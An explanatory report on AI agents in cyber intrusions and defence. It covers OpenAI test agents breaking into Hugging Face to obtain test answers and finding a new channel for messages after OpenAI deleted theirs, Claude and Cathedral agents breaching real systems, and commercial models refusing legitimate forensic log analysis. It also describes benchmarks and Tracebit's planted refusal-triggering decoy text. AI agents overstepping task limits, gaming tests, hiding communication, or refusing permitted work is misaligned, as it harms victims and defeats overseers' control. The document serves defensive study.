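Another intrusion, in May 2026, was much faster. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real*, a second-hand account by a security vendor, reports that the company Sysdig recorded an AI agent exploiting a flaw in a public notebook server and stealing a database in under an hour. The attacker spread the requests over 11 IP addresses, so blocking one would have achieved little. A team that takes an hour to open a new alert could not have prevented the theft.

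### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented case began by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Once the agents could run code on one part of the system, they gained administrator access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. They stayed inside for about two and a half days, according to an extract from Hugging Face's timeline that skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

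A defending language model helped detect a break-in at Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the model sorts the company's security signals, and that connections among those signals exposed the break-in.

However, Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* adds that the alarm failed to get people's attention. Staff had also overlooked several days of blocked attempts, which many SIEM systems classify as informational. The intruders spread through the network over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The model seems to have worked, and the delay came after the alarm.

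Models also sped up the investigation. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 recorded events and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but they refused much of the work because the logs were full of attack commands. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face advises other companies to test such a model before they need it. Running the model on their own servers also keeps stolen passwords in the logs inside the company.

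Access to the most capable models doesn't guarantee quick detection. OpenAI took longer than its victim, Hugging Face, to understand what was happening. According to Willison's timeline, which is based on a talk by OpenAI, the company discovered on 4 July that agents were misusing an internal software store, after their activity had crashed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw and deleted the messages the agents had left for one another, but four days later the agents found another way to communicate. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruders had used them. OpenAI realised only then, 11 days after the attack began, that its own agents were responsible.

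### Two more cases involving Anthropic

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had entered real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the models were deliberately running without their usual cyber safeguards and reached the internet because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. Hiner reports in the newsletter The Deep View that Claude entered three organisations through weak passwords and exposed connections, and that nobody there detected it. Ordinary security measures might have prevented these intrusions without any defending model.

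AI agents from Cathedral, a security start-up, later broke into Anthropic's own systems, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Chowdhary (2026) explains in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that Cathedral was testing under Anthropic's programme for outside researchers, and that its agents got in through other companies' sales, personnel and IT software. Cathedral says the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages.

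Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of this activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. This response was much better than Hugging Face's, but it came after the agents had reached confidential data. Chowdhary's article doesn't mention a model used for defence. Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the intrusion was and whether Cathedral disclosed all of its testing.

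These cases can't be turned into a success rate, because companies may not mention attacks that their software stopped quickly, and nobody can report an attack that went unnoticed. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, describes its cases as the most notable rather than typical. None of the hacking cases involved Claude Fable or a Mythos-class model, so they may also understate what attackers could do with Anthropic's best models.

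### Exercises between attacking and defending agents

In exercises, researchers can count the failed attacks that public accounts leave out. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) used contests in which some agents tried to break into machines while others tried to secure them. The defending agents patched successfully 54.3% of the time, and the attacking agents gained a first foothold 28.3% of the time. But the defenders' advantage disappeared when the researchers added operational constraints. This matters because a patch that keeps attackers out by shutting down a web shop also stops its sales.

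The two percentages also measure success at different tasks, so the higher one doesn't show which side is ahead. Even if a defender fixes half the flaws, an attacker may need only one of those that remain.

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) pitted alias1, a model from Alias Robotics, against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 20-minute matches on ten machines. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent per machine. Between 40% and 50% of the matches ended in a tie, and few attacks succeeded. Across the benchmark as a whole, models were even worse at defending than at attacking, which conflicts with the 54.3% result. The models are now old and 20 minutes is very short, so neither study is much evidence of who would win today.

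*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), a more informative study, ran attacking agents on simulated networks, first with no defenders and then with defending agents. Attackers succeeded 41–100% of the time without defenders and 0–55% with them. On one group of eight networks with 2 to 30 machines each, the best defences stopped attackers from stealing any of the target data, for as little as $1.31 per session. If a session lasted an hour, continuous protection would cost about $31 a day.

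After 48 minutes on a simulated military network, attackers facing a defending agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 had taken none of the 15 machines. On a business network, the same kind of agent didn't keep attackers out, but they took three times as long to break in and captured 45% fewer machines. The extra time is valuable because an intruder who needs 36 hours instead of 12 is still at work when the morning shift arrives and can respond.

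The comparison is with undefended networks, so it doesn't show how much an agent would add to a competent SOC. At the top of the range, attackers also beat the defending agent about half the time in some scenarios. The study identifies monitoring as the deciding factor, because every successful move to another machine relied on credentials. Hugging Face had the same weakness. According to Kaspersky, the intruders used a single key to register 181 devices without setting off an alert.

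### Text that makes an attacker's model stop

An attacker's agent has to read what it finds, so defenders can use prompt injection too. The security company Tracebit hides short texts in its canaries, which are decoys such as fake passwords that nobody has a legitimate reason to open. According to *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026), it does this because canaries reliably detected AI intruders in an earlier Tracebit test of ten frontier models, but such agents can take over a cloud account in minutes, before anybody responds to the alert.

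The decoy contains hidden text that touches on a subject the model's developer or supplier has forbidden. When the attacking agent opens the decoy, the model refuses to continue or the supplier's filter blocks the request, and the attack stops. Opening the decoy also alerts the defender. The defender has to choose a subject to suit the model, because developers forbid different things.

Tracebit's *Context Bombs* (2026) describes 152 runs with five models in a cloud account that had about 300 resources and ten deliberate weaknesses. The table shows the average percentage of runs with each result.

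| Result | Ordinary account | Account with planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained full administrator's access | 57 | 5 |
| Attacker gained that access and a lasting foothold | 36 | 1 |
| Attacker exploited at least one weakness | 91 | 15 |

The formula *c*/*p* gives 20 runs per takeover, instead of fewer than two, for an attacker who simply repeated the attack. The strongest attacker, Claude Opus 4.8, gained administrator access in 93% of the ordinary runs and in none of those with the planted text. Tracebit had permission to use Opus for hacking tests, but the planted text still worked because it concerned a different forbidden subject.

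Tracebit sells canaries, and the models weren't told about the planted text. The ordinary account also contained no decoy, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the forbidden text and a suspicious-looking password. The forbidden text is still the most likely explanation for such a large drop.

In *Prompt Injections for Defense*, Schneier (2026) points out the main limit, which is that the method works only on models with safeguards, because all the text does is trigger a refusal. Attackers can run an open model on their own machines, where no supplier filters the requests, and further training can remove the model's own tendency to refuse. Schneier expects more attackers to use such models, none of which Tracebit had tested.

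Tracebit tested GLM-5.2 through an outside supplier and found that the planted text reduced how often the model gained administrator access from 64% to 6%. Hugging Face ran the same model on its own servers and analysed real attack commands without being blocked. The two tasks involved different subjects, so this isn't proof, but it suggests that some of the refusals may come from the supplier and not the model.

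The alert doesn't depend on the model's safeguards, because opening the decoy triggers it whatever the model does next. In Tracebit's tests, every attack that exploited a weakness set off an alert. The planted text takes little effort to add to a decoy, but a defender who relied on it alone would be protected only from attackers who choose a model whose safeguards respond to it.

### The case for defenders

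Defenders know their own systems. They know which password is fake and which server should never contact the internet, while an intruder has to find out by trying things. Those attempts create evidence. Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions at Hugging Face failed. If each action had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a person investigate, and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one did so would be

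1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁷⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 83%.

This formula favours an attacker who tries a screen repeatedly, but it can favour the defender when the repeated attempts happen inside a network, as long as somebody looks at the alerts.

Defenders can also run attacking agents against their own systems every night and fix the weaknesses they find before a criminal exploits them. Cathedral's test did this for Anthropic, though not entirely amicably. Defenders can share what they learn, too. A company that supplies a model can see one attacker working on 30 targets, which no single victim can see, and can then warn the victims and close the accounts, as Anthropic did. The supplier can't see this activity when the attacker runs an open model.

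### The case for attackers

Attackers lose little when an attempt fails. Kaspersky estimates that an AI agent might try 500 routes where a human hacker would try five, so weaknesses that a company had dismissed as impractical become worth exploiting. Attackers can also practise on guard models that anybody can download. Unlike defenders, they don't have to keep a web shop running, and usage policies don't stop those who run open models.

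Speed also favours attackers. Hiner cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that attackers exploit 88% of known flaws within two days. This presumably means 88% of the flaws that attackers exploit at all, since they exploit only about 1.4% of those recorded. Many organisations take far longer than two days to install a patch, and the backlog of unfixed flaws is growing.

Needing human approval may slow defenders less than it seems. The spies in Anthropic's account also had people approve important steps, but the reviews took minutes because somebody was available. A SOC could come close to that speed if it keeps a person on call and prepares simple approval requests, but not if it leaves weekend alerts until Monday, however good its model is.

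### What would settle it

Attackers' advantage in speed is well documented, but it isn't clear how much of it comes from AI. Kaspersky notes that some ransomware groups already broke in within hours without AI. A fair comparison would need the times of entry, first alert and containment for AI-run and human-run attacks on similar organisations. Public accounts of live attacks are too few and too incomplete for that, and they contain even less information about cost.

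The best-documented cases also involve unusual attackers. OpenAI's agents were trying to get test answers and, according to Forlini, ran every destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems in simulation mode. Cathedral was looking for flaws to report. A thief or saboteur with the same access could have done far more damage in the same time.

The live cases provide almost no evidence about the specialised models that vendors recommend. The victims and investigators name two defending models, Claude and GLM-5.2, and both are general-purpose. None of these intruders got in by hiding instructions in an email, web page or log for somebody else's assistant to read. The spies jailbroke Claude, and the other intruders exploited ordinary software flaws, weak passwords or stolen credentials. It is therefore still unclear how well guard models stop prompt injection by real attackers.
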